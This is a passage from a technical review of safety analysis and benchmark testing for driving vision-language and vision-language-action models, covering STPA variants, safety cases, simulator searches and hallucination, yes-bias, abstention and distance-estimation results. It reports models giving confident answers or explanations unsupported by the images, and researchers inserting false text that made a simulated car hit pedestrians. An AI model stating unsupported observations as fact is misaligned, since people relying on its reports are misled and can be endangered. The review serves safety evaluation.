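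An analyst can still specify an experiment in which the car drives the same street three times, past a tall van, past a car low enough to see a pedestrian over, and past an empty parking lane. If the car's speed is the same each time, the policy is not responding to hidden space. If the car slows only for the van, the policy is responding to something about the van, though perhaps only its size. Another run past an equally large object that hides nothing, such as an open trailer, would help show whether the policy is responding to size or to hidden space.

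Some of these remedies transfer to a single network better than others. Developers can't use labels for hidden areas to train a network that learns only from driven paths, unless they add a decoder that predicts those areas. Without one, they would need recordings or simulated drives in which the car slows down beside parked vans. The requirement to respond to hidden road users transfers well, and engineers can use the speed limit as the pass criterion. Engineers can use behaviour-based analysis to decide what to require of a single network and how to test it, but the analysis offers little guidance on how to repair the network if it fails.

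### UniSTPA: looking for causes in the development process

Analysts may be able to recover some of the missing diagnosis from the way developers built the network. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if every part works. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives, and ask how each command could be unsafe. Ordinary STPA would show an end-to-end driving network as a single box. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows what is inside that box and extends the diagram back to the start of development, using a Level 3 system for highways as its example.

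They begin with four losses to avoid: injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and the erosion of users' trust. They then list six hazards that could lead to these losses:

- The car is in the wrong position in its lane.
- It is too close to other road users.
- It follows an unreasonable path.
- It drives outside its ODD.
- It responds wrongly to traffic signals.
- It fails to hand over control safely when the system degrades.

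The control diagram covers five stages: information gathering, data preparation, closed-loop training, verification and deployment. Developers and software are both controllers in the diagram, so choosing training scenes is a control action, just as braking is. The training stage has separate boxes for perception, navigation, and prediction with planning.

Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A command can be missing, wrong or badly timed, or it can last for the wrong length of time. Kou and colleagues list fourteen examples, eleven of which arise before the car is deployed. They trace causes and write safety requirements for some of the fourteen. The table shows one example from each stage.

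| Stage | Unsafe control action | Hazard | One possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The training scenes omit weaving traffic at highway ramps | Unsafe distance, unreasonable path | Developers overlooked regional differences in ramp design | Build a library of merging scenes from several regions |
| Data preparation | Processing fails to resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed | Wrong lane position, unsafe distance | The software favours one sensor when it should not | Assess each sensor's reliability continuously |
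| Closed-loop training | The prediction and planning part misjudges other drivers' lane changes | Unsafe distance, unreasonable path | The training score gives these predictions too little weight | Redesign the training score |
| Verification | The validator misses conflicting paths in dense, fast traffic | Unsafe distance, unreasonable path | The test library lacks such traffic | Add these scenes and set criteria for coverage |
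| Deployment | The car leaves its ODD without prompting the driver to take over | Driving outside the ODD, failed handover | The warning takes too long to reach the driver display | Design a faster link for safety messages |

The hidden pedestrian fits this scheme too. The hazard is an unsafe distance, and the unsafe control action is leaving scenes with hidden pedestrians out of the training data. One cause might be that developers collected ordinary drives, in which people rarely step out from behind vans. The requirement would then be to stage or simulate more of these scenes. An analyst could write this about a single network without looking inside it.

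Kou and colleagues limit their method to jointly trained modular systems because the fine-grained part of the analysis needs named components. Three of the fourteen unsafe actions they list concern a particular component: perception overlooks small debris, navigation misreads an instruction at an interchange, and prediction misjudges lane changes. In a network that goes straight from pixels to control, all three would show up only as bad paths. The other eleven would still be worth checking. The proposed safety monitors would be harder to keep in such a network, because one of them evaluates perception while the car is driving.

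Named parts can also make the diagram look more informative than it is. An arrow from prediction to planning suggests that the planner uses the readable forecast, but UniAD's planner mostly bypasses it. An analyst could therefore identify a poor forecast as a cause when it did not affect the planned path.

The claim that ordinary STPA would miss most of these problems is also weaker than it sounds, because Kou and colleagues didn't have a second team analyse the same car with the ordinary method. The result follows largely from their decision to include development, which STPA studies usually leave out. Some of their requirements also prescribe a design without setting a standard of performance. One calls for temporal attention, a network mechanism for relating successive moments, to improve the recognition of lane changes. An auditor could confirm that the network has this mechanism even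 if its predictions were poor.

### RAISE: hazards that arrive as instructions

If a VLA accepts spoken requests, the analyst has another input to consider. Under ISO's definitions, a dangerous request might count as direct misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend and that can itself trigger hazardous behaviour. That label is awkward if the manufacturer advertises that the car follows passengers' instructions.

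Yu and colleagues built their safety-case templates from SimLingo using a method called RAISE. They began with a conventional hazard analysis, listing five functions the system should perform, such as reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then asked how each function could fail in situations such as overtaking or reversing, and rated the resulting events by severity, likelihood and controllability. They set safety goals for the most serious hazards.

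They extend this analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the system follows a harmless instruction in the same situations. They use the hazards in the template for rejecting instructions and the safe events in the template for accepting them. The top claim of the finished safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use when it drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The narrower claims below it cover particular situations, and each needs evidence.

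This approach suits a system without module outputs because engineers can observe both the instruction and the manoeuvre that follows. They still need to decide which instructions are dangerous, and Yu and colleagues stress that this depends on context. "Speed up" may be harmless on an open road but dangerous beside the parked van, even if nobody is standing behind it. The analyst must already have recognised hidden space as a hazard to label that instruction correctly, because RAISE can only organise knowledge that the analyst already has.

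The template for accepting safe instructions doesn't account for dangerous refusals like the one in the Talk2Drive experiment. Yu and colleagues don't rate the risk of safe events because they consider them harmless by definition. They justify accepting safe instructions mainly by the need to reach the destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. The method could cover dangerous refusals by treating wrongful refusal as another malfunction and rating it in every situation. A refused "stop" would presumably be rated far riskier than a refused lane change.

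### Searching for conditions in a simulator

Instead of reasoning toward triggering conditions, engineers can generate many scenes and record which ones lead to a violation. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, give a definition that suits this approach. Let $\theta$ be a complete description of a scenario lasting until time $T$, and let $g(t)$ measure how comfortably the system meets a safety constraint at time $t$. The scenario is a triggering condition if

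$$g(t)<0\quad\text{for some }t\in[0,T].$$

For the parked van, $g$ could be the distance at which a pedestrian would become visible minus the car's stopping distance. At 30 km/h, $g$ is $10-8.5=1.5$ metres. At 50 km/h, it is $10-19=-9$ metres, so the simulator flags the scene even if no pedestrian appears. If engineers instead defined $g$ as the car's clearance from actual pedestrians, the same drive would pass whenever nobody stepped out. The search depends on engineers choosing the right constraint, which behaviour-based analysis helps them do.

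This definition works for any system, however opaque, because it refers only to behaviour. Hodge and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles in a circular room while avoiding obstacles. One language model generated the obstacle layouts and a second critiqued them. The simulator ran each layout fifty times, and the results determined whether the next layouts should be similar or different. This method found more failures than placing obstacles at random. In ISO 21448 terms, it turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones.

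This search flags entire scenarios without explaining the failures, whereas ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition within a scenario. In the street scene, what it flags includes the van, its colour, the low sun and the bicycle on the pavement. Hodge and colleagues propose narrowing this down by grouping the failed layouts by themes in their written descriptions, such as dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point.

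But a language model wrote those descriptions while designing the layouts, so they are poor evidence of why the robot failed. In one of the three worst layouts, the robot collided with obstacles 89 times in 50 runs. The description of that layout includes both a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point and a revision that supposedly thinned them out to leave a clear corridor. Changing one feature at a time and rerunning the scene would be a better way to find the cause.

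The definition also classifies any scenario without an observed violation as known and safe, which overstates the evidence. The robot chooses its actions partly at random, so the same layout can be safe in one run and produce a collision in the next. Even fifty independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level.

### When the component is the whole driver

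Engineers eventually have to translate requirements for the vehicle into requirements for the network. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, covers the development and monitoring of AI components in road vehicles. As Nolte and colleagues point out, its process begins only after engineers have analysed the whole system and written safety requirements for it. It does not explain how to derive requirements for a particular network from those for the system.

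Werling and colleagues object more specifically to an assumption in ISO/PAS 8800, that someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for its components, such as a maximum error rate for pedestrian detection. They argue that nobody has done this for systems at Level 3 and above. ISO 21448 suggests making the division but is vague about how.

If a single network does all the driving, its safety target is the vehicle's target, so there is nothing to divide. But "cause fewer injuries than human drivers" gives developers almost no guidance on what to change. The requirement from Nolte and colleagues for labelled hidden areas in the training data is more practical, though it doesn't specify how many examples are enough or how well the trained system must perform.

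The gap grows when the carmaker did not train the model. Feakins and colleagues distinguish upstream assurance of the general-purpose model, as its developer built it, from downstream assurance of its use in a particular vehicle. The carmaker is responsible for downstream assurance but has little control over upstream assurance. It can require the car to slow down beside parked vans, but the developer probably never trained or tested the model for that.

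ISO/PAS 8800 addresses part of this under "value alignment", meaning that a system's behaviour fits human values and the intended purpose. Feakins and colleagues find only a few short sections on the subject and examine five methods that the specification suggests. Reward modelling, which trains a model toward preferred behaviour, is expensive and usually left to the developer. A carmaker can test the model adversarially, test its robustness on a well-defined task, or adopt an ethical framework. It can also write instructions about values into the model's prompt. This is cheap, but some critics object to it because it relies on the model to follow the rules meant to restrain it.

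Fine-tuning gives the carmaker more influence, but Feakins and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour. A carmaker that fine-tuned a bought-in model on more scenes with parked vans would therefore need to repeat its other safety tests.

To show what assurance would require, they draft a safety argument about delayed steering, with one branch for misaligned behaviour and another for slow responses. They leave both branches incomplete. It is unclear, for example, how a safety monitor for the language model would work. These gaps are a useful result of an analysis done on paper, because they show what evidence a carmaker would still need.

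### From possible causes to rates

None of these analyses shows how often anything happens. Werling and colleagues provide a formula that makes clear what is missing. For brief events such as a pedestrian stepping out, the expected number of injuries per hour is

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}}=\lambda_s\,p_b\,p_c\,p_i.$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is how often the scene occurs per hour, $p_b$ is the probability that the car then behaves hazardously, $p_c$ is the probability that this behaviour leads to a collision, and $p_i$ is the probability that the collision causes an injury. Analysis on paper can identify the scene and the behaviour, but the values have to come from elsewhere. BMW's method uses sources such as fleet data for the frequency of scenes, simulations for collisions and accident statistics for injuries.

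Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in every 100 hours of driving, that half of the car's hazardous responses lead to a collision, and that 30% of collisions cause a severe injury. If the target for this scene is at most $1.5\times10^{-8}$ severe injuries per hour, the car may behave hazardously in at most one encounter in 100,000. If encounters were ten times as common, the limit would be one in a million. An analyst who correctly identified every cause on paper could still get the required performance wrong by a factor of ten by misjudging how often these encounters happen.

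The design of the system affects how much testing it takes to demonstrate such a low rate. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice respectively. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated miss probabilities are $p_1=1/1002$, $p_2=2/1002$ and $p_3=3/1002$. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is

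$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

Engineers who could observe only whether the car stopped would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate. Knowing how the parts work together reduces the data they need by a factor of about 100. They cannot use this calculation for a single network that has no separate outputs to test.

The calculation fits the hidden pedestrian poorly, however, because it assumes that the sensors miss independently, and a parked van can block the camera, lidar and radar together. If that happened in one encounter in 1,000, the car would fail to brake in time about ninety times as often as calculated, unless it had already slowed down. For this hazard, the modular stack's main advantage is that engineers can inspect and test its rule for slowing down beside hidden spaces.

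## Question-answering tests: hallucinated scene descriptions and answers that ignore the image

Analysis on paper can identify a false scene description as a possible cause of a crash, but only testing shows how often a VLM produces one. In the basic test, researchers ask the model a question about a road photograph and compare its answer with what was there. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the photograph. Most cars in most scenes are driving straight, so a model that answered "going ahead" about every car would often be right. Researchers therefore repeat the question after degrading, altering or removing the image. If the correct answer depends on the image, the model should change its answer or decline to give one.

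### Answers without an image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve VLMs on its own benchmark, DriveBench, which contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions cover perception (what an object is doing), prediction (what it will do next), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (how the car is about to steer, and how fast it will go). The 17 test settings are clean images, fifteen kinds of corruption such as fog or a splashed lens, and a text-only setting in which the image is completely black. The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests, because all the frames derive from 200 moments in nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore.

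Another language model, GPT-3.5, scored the answers out of 100. The table shows the scores of two general models and one fine-tuned for driving. Each cell lists the scores for clean, corrupted and black images, in that order.

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL 72B | DriveLM (tuned for driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 |
| Prediction | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 |
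| Planning | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |

GPT-4o scored about as well with a black image as with a clear photograph. Planning scores fell relatively little in all three models, presumably because advice such as keeping a safe distance suits nearly any road. The steep falls in prediction scores are harder to interpret, because the best response to a black image is to say that the question can't be answered, but the scoring compares every response with the answer that fits the original photograph. Some of the responses behind Qwen2-VL's drop to 5.6 may therefore be sensible refusals.

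Multiple-choice accuracy is cleaner evidence because a fluent explanation doesn't raise the score. On perception questions with three options, GPT-4o was correct 59.0% of the time with the image and 59.5% without it. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model must have found clues in the question. The questions identify each object by camera and pixel position, which Xie and colleagues think is often enough to guess how it is moving. On behaviour questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25.5% with the image and 24.0% without it, but that result means little because those questions have four options and the model was already at chance level with the image.

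People answered 93.3% of the perception questions correctly on clean images and did much worse on corrupted ones. Most models' accuracy barely changed, and the black-image results suggest that this was because they ignored the images, not because they were robust to corruption. Some models did respond to corruption when the question named its type. GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images then fell by 13 points, and models expressed more uncertainty, which a driving system would need to do without being told about the corruption.

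Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, repeated the blank-image test with six small open models, which again scored well without any visual evidence. When asked for explanations, the models often gave confident driving advice with no image, although they sometimes refused.

### Scores that reward fluent answers

Part of the problem is that many driving benchmarks score answers with BLEU or ROUGE, formulas from translation and summarisation research that measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. "There is a red light ahead" and "there is a green light ahead" differ by only one word. Xie and colleagues found that answers with nearly the same ROUGE score could receive very different grades from GPT-3.5. DriveLM beat the other models by a wide margin on ROUGE but fell behind GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when GPT-3.5 did the grading.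 Xie and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly taught DriveLM the expected sentence pattern.

Grading by a language model has problems too, because the grade depends on the information the model receives. In one example, an answer received 86 points when GPT-3.5 had only the marking scheme and the correct answer. It received 65 when GPT-3.5 also had the question, and 60 when it had both the question and a description of the object. In another example, with simulated water on the lens, Qwen2-VL listed pedestrians and traffic lights that were not visible in the images, but its answer still received 60 points.

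### A habit of answering yes

Yes/no questions are easy to grade, but they allow a different bias. Gangisetty and colleagues used 520 images from nuScenes and BDD100K, another public driving dataset, with 26,788 yes/no question-answer pairs. They used fixed rules to derive the correct answers from existing labels for weather, traffic lights and road users. One question was whether the driver should turn on the headlights. In the adverse-weather task, overall accuracy ranged from 60.1% to 78.3%.

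The *affirmation gap* shows what such averages conceal. It is a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes, minus its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no:

$$G=A_{\text{yes}}-A_{\text{no}}.$$

For Moondream, the gap is $76.0-46.5=29.5$ points. Moondream answered yes to more than half of the questions whose correct answer was no. The table gives all six models' results on the adverse-weather task as percentages, with the gap in points.

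| Model | Overall | Correct answer yes | Correct answer no | Affirmation gap (points) | Answers changed by altered weather | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | +29.5 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | −42.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | −7.0 | 32.6 | 44.2 |
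| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | +18.4 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | −6.2 | 34.2 | 73.4 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy, but they would fail differently in a car. PaliGemma is wrong about equally often whether the correct answer is yes or no, while SmolVLM misses more than half the cases where the answer is yes. Yes is the cautious answer when the question is whether to slow down, but not when the question is whether overtaking is safe.

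A model can have a small gap between its accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions without using the image. If it answered yes at random with probability $q$, it would be right on a share $q$ of the "yes" questions and $1-q$ of the "no" questions, so the two accuracies would add up to 100%. Moondream's add up to 122.5% and LLaVA-OV's to 156.0%. LLaVA-OV therefore distinguishes "yes" questions from "no" questions much better, though some of this may come from the wording of the questions.

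The same bias distorts the results on junction scenes from nuScenes, where the questions cover where road users are, what they will do and how the car should respond. Qwen2.5-VL scored highest, at 78.8%, but it was right on only 51.3% of the questions whose answer was yes, compared with 88.0% of those whose answer was no. These figures imply that the answer was no for about three quarters of the questions, so a program that always answered no would score higher than any of the other five models. Every model did badly on planning questions, where the best score was 62.3%.

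### Changing the weather and the wording

To test whether answers follow the image, Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to 24 clear-weather photographs. The models changed between 13.4% and 39.3% of their answers. A higher rate is not always better, because fog should affect an answer about headlights but not one about the number of lanes, and a model that answered at random would also change its answers often. Moondream's low rate is more worrying because the model answered only 36.6% of questions about clear daytime scenes correctly and kept recommending bad-weather precautions for them.

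Models may also process artificial weather differently from real weather. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) instead uses recordings made in real bad weather and tests whether models can judge what is observable in them.

Five of the six models scored near or below chance on negated questions. A model that always ignored the word "not" would score 100% minus its normal accuracy. For Moondream that would be 39.9%, close to its actual 36.6%. For LLaVA-OV it would be 21.7%, but the model scored 44.2%, so it took account of the negation some of the time. Qwen2.5-VL did almost as well on negated questions as on ordinary ones, but scored only 56.8% on negated questions about the nuScenes junctions. In a car, this weakness would matter most for spoken requests and for written rules such as "do not overtake near a crossing".

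### Recognising when the images are not enough

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether models decline to answer when the images don't provide enough evidence. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions, each with two sets of nuScenes images. One set contains enough evidence to answer the question, while the other lacks something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving. The question and the facts are the same for both sets, but the correct response to the incomplete set is to abstain.

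In tests on 2,830 of these questions, five open models still answered between 30% and 71% of the time when they had too little evidence. The best model, Gemma 4, responded correctly to both versions of only 44% of the questions. Ordinary accuracy can hide this failure. Qwen3-VL was right on 83.2% of questions about motion when it had enough images, but it responded correctly to both versions of only 1.1% of them.

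Requiring a model to abstain from answering is a strict standard for driving. A parked car usually looks parked even in one frame, and a planner may perform better with a good guess than with no answer, provided the guess is labeled as one.

### Do models built for driving do better?

Most of these models are general-purpose, and many are small. Fine-tuning for driving does not guarantee improvement. Dolphins, which its developers fine-tuned on BDD images, scored only 8.8 out of 100 on DriveBench's behaviour questions, which use nuScenes images.

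Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA with ten billion parameters, writes a short reason before each path it plans. For *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran it in a simulator that reconstructs real drives and checked 150 of its explanations by hand. They judged 50 unreliable, and 43 of those made a claim about the scene that the images did not support. They rated 40 of the 52 explanations for following another vehicle reliable, but only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes to cover many kinds of behaviour, so the one-in-three figure does not estimate the rate in everyday driving. They also rejected claims that might have been true but could not be confirmed from the images.

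Hallucination rates also vary widely between driving models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the CARLA simulator. In scenes with pedestrians, a VLA called ORION had a hallucination rate of 60% to 72%, even though its training data came from CARLA. Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, had rates of 3% to 21%, although they had trained on real roads.

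There is also good evidence that driving models' descriptions respond to real objects in the image. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took 425 cases across both Alpamayo models and a third VLA, AutoVLA, and edited out of the camera images the objects that the model had given as the reason for its action. The new explanations no longer cited the missing object, though the path did not always match the new text. The method cannot test invented objects, because there is nothing in the image to erase.

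The evidence on large commercial models is more limited. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for people. The low human score suggests that many questions were hard or ambiguous, so the difference isn't very informative. GPT-4o scored 42%, 13 points below the smaller GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 90% of the questions, so the researchers excluded it. None of these tests includes the strongest general models of late 2026, whose error rates could be quite different.

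### From a false description to a hazard

If a planner uses the text, an invented obstacle can make the car stop unnecessarily. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck while its text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. It did not complete the route in any of its four attempts. When Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time. On a busy road, a car that stopped like this could be hit from behind.

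A missed obstacle is more directly dangerous. The same researchers put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car had always stopped when it used its own text, but with the false text it hit the pedestrian in all four runs. It also hit a pedestrian standing in the middle of the lane in three of four runs. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. False text may therefore do the most harm when the visual evidence is weak, such as when a parked van half hides a pedestrian. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo and may have made it rely more on text. The researchers also wrote the false text, so the result doesn't show how often Alpamayo would make such an error.

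Missing a pedestrian would not affect a model's score on some measures of hallucination. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) divides the number of hallucinations in an image by the number of distinct objects in either the true list or the model's list. Suppose the scene contains a car, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and the model invents a bus. If only invented objects count as hallucinations, the ratio is 1/4 whether or not the model lists the pedestrian.

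A wrong reason for a right action is harder to catch because nothing bad happens at first. In one explanation that Yu, Feng and Elbaum examined, Alpamayo proposed keeping its distance from a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. Keeping a distance is usually harmless, so a test of the car's behaviour alone would probably miss the error. In DriveBench, GPT-4o seems to have taken artificial motion blur as a sign that the car was driving fast. The car was driving fast, and the answer received 100 points, but the same reasoning would fail on a blurred image from a slow car.

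### Reducing the errors, or their influence

The largest measured gains come from training models to abstain. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das fine-tuned two models on pairs of sufficient and insufficient image sets. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 30.4% to 0.4% for Gemma 4 and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL. Both models also became more accurate when the evidence was sufficient, so they had not simply learned to refuse. Qwen3-VL needed separate training to improve at locating all the relevant objects. The test scenes were new, but the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, and it used only undegraded images, so a model that has learned to abstain when a frame is missing may still answer confidently in fog.

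Methods that do not retrain the model have produced smaller and less consistent gains. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses a model's own attention values to emphasise relevant parts of the image. The method raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 7.4 points from 45.5% on questions from French driving-theory tests, and by 8.0 points from 50.0% on nuScenes questions, but lowered it by 4.1 points on questions about distance and movement. Artificial glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on nuScenes questions from 42.1% to 29.5%, and the method recovered 5.4 points of the loss.

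A model's confidence is often a poor guide to its errors, so a planner can't always use it to decide which descriptions to give less weight. On clean nuScenes images, a small version of Gemma 4 was right 38.0% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 54.7 points on average. Visual Evidence Augmentation helped Alpamayo answer more driving-theory questions correctly but made its confidence less reliable. The method also took extra time, up to about three seconds for one model.

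Another approach accepts that some descriptions will be wrong and limits their effect on the path. Alpamayo 1.5 generates a path in a series of small steps. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, calculate each step once with the reasoning text and once without it, then combine the results:

$$v=v_{\text{without}}+w\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}}).$$

At $w=1$ the model works as usual, and at $w=0$ the text has no influence. A small trained controller chooses $w$ at each step. With the controller, the car completed 262 of 300 simulated scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, up from 252. At-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7. Each version drove each scene only once, so chance could explain part of the difference. Removing the text increased at-fault collisions to 21, so the text seems to help on balance, or at least the model has learned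 to depend on having some.

### What a deployed car would do with a wrong answer

A false description may not affect the path of a car that uses a VLM as only one of several inputs. If the VLM in Waymo's system missed the pedestrian at the junction, the separate encoder could still detect them. Accuracy on yes/no questions would also be a poor measure of how much that VLM helps or harms the driving, because text is only part of its output.

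This protection is weaker when the car has to interpret a police officer's hand signals. If the VLM mistakes "stop" for "go", an object list that includes the officer does not correct the error. Waymo's separate path check might keep the car from hitting the officer, but it would not necessarily keep the car from entering the junction against the signal.

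## Measurement tests: distance, position and motion in vision-language models

A VLM that correctly reports a pedestrian ahead is of little use to a planner unless it also gives the distance. Whether the car must brake depends on the gap in metres and the closing speed, and dividing the first by the second gives the time to collision. Gangisetty and colleagues asked where road users were at junctions, but only in yes/no questions. Other benchmarks require numerical answers and compare them with lidar-based measurements.

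### From pixels to metres

A single photograph has no built-in scale. For a pedestrian of height $H$ who appears $h$ pixels tall in a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels, the pinhole relation gives the distance:

$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}.$$

With $f=1{,}000$, a 1.7-metre pedestrian who is 50 pixels tall stands 34 metres away. If the network measures 45 pixels instead, the estimated distance rises to about 38 metres. The same pixel error changes the estimate more at long range. At 85 metres the pedestrian is 20 pixels tall, and measuring one pixel too few adds about 4.5 metres to the estimate.

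The relation also needs the person's real height and the camera's focal length, which the image doesn't directly show. A 1.2-metre child who appears 50 pixels tall is 24 metres away, compared with 34 metres for the adult. If the camera's focal length were 1,200 pixels, the adult would be about 41 metres away.

Ordinary VLM training prepares a model poorly for this calculation. A typical image encoder divides the picture into square patches, often 14 pixels wide, so a pedestrian 50 pixels tall spans about three and a half of them. Training on captions rewards the encoder for recognising a pedestrian, and much less for preserving the exact positions of the head and feet. Captions also rarely mention distances or focal lengths. *Embodied3DBench* (2026) links GPT-5's high rate of metric errors to the model's reliance on 2D images from the internet.

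The model then outputs its answer as text, as EMMA does with coordinates. Standard language-model training scores the model on the probability it assigned to the correct text. If the true distance is 34 metres, this training need not penalise an answer of 94 more than an answer of 35.

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, assuming the same half-second reaction as in the parked-van example but gentler braking, at 6 metres per second squared. A model that overestimates distance by half would estimate those 23 metres as about 34.5, so a planner using that estimate would calculate that it had more than 11 metres to spare. If the planner waited until the estimate fell to 23 metres, the pedestrian would really be about 15 metres away, and the car would hit them at roughly 35 km/h.

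### Relations and distances

*NuScenes-SpatialQA* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) generated about 3.5 million questions from nuScenes, calculated the answers from the dataset's lidar-based labels, and tested six open models. On yes/no questions about relations, such as whether one object is larger than or to the left of another, the models averaged between 51% and 60%, barely better than guessing. None scored above 51% on whether one object was in front of or behind another.

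The models were much worse at estimating distances. The best model got only 13.7% of distances right to within 25%, and the models' average errors ranged from 14.7 to 33.8 metres. Yet four of the six estimated the length of objects to within 25% more than 70% of the time. A model can do that without measuring anything, because most cars are four to five metres long. These results probably overstate the models' abilities, since Tian and colleagues excluded objects that were partly hidden or appeared small.

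From the 7-billion to the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6, accuracy on measurements fell from 33.9% to 20.4%, while accuracy on relations rose from 49.8% to 60.8%. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the spatial-reasoning scores of four of the five models tested this way.

*SURDS* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) found a similar split in larger models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 77.3% on left-right order and 69.3% on comparing distances, where random answers scored about 12% and 9%. When it had to choose the range containing an object's distance, it scored 33.0%, slightly below the random score of 34.3%. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 44.0% on the same task. GPT-4o scored 2.5%, so far below random that refusals or badly formatted answers are a more likely explanation than poor depth perception.

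Gemini scored 20.0% on front-behind questions, against 11.9% for random answers. It could often compare distances, so some of its errors may come from ambiguous wording. "In front of the van" can mean nearer to the camera or ahead of the van's bonnet, and a planner must distinguish the two.

A car also has to combine several camera views. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,600 questions about scenes from nuScenes and two other driving datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to some of the multiple-choice questions. The last column shows the effect of giving the model a text map of object positions produced by a separate detector and depth estimator.

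| Question | Chance | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far is an object from the car? | 25.8 | 78.2 | 51.3 | 65.0 |
| How far apart are two objects? | 25.5 | 57.1 | 35.8 | 62.0 |
| Which object is closer to the car? | 49.9 | 85.0 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| Where is one object, seen from another? | 24.3 | 100 | 49.4 | 67.2 |
| Would the car get closer by moving a given way? | 49.7 | 100 | 88.4 | 93.9 |
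| How long would the car or an object take to reach another? | 24.0 | 72.7 | 37.7 | 58.4 |

People also struggled to judge the distance between two objects, so failing that question doesn't by itself make a driver unsafe. The travel-time question is more worrying because it is closest to estimating a time to collision. Even the modest scores partly reflect guesswork, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% across the whole benchmark with images and 53.8% without them.

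When Gemini had to answer in metres, its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was 10.7 metres for distances from the car and 28.6 metres for distances between objects. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports an error of 7.78 metres, 40.9% lower than before, for the newest driving model with a result on this benchmark. In one example, the model estimated a distance of 22.93 metres as 22 metres.

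Its developers attribute the improvement to familiar patterns, such as the spacing of parked cars and dashed lane markings, rather than to precise internal geometry. People use such cues too, but lane markings differ between countries, so the improvement may not transfer everywhere. An error of 7.78 metres is about a third of the 23 metres needed to stop, though it would matter little for a car 100 metres away.

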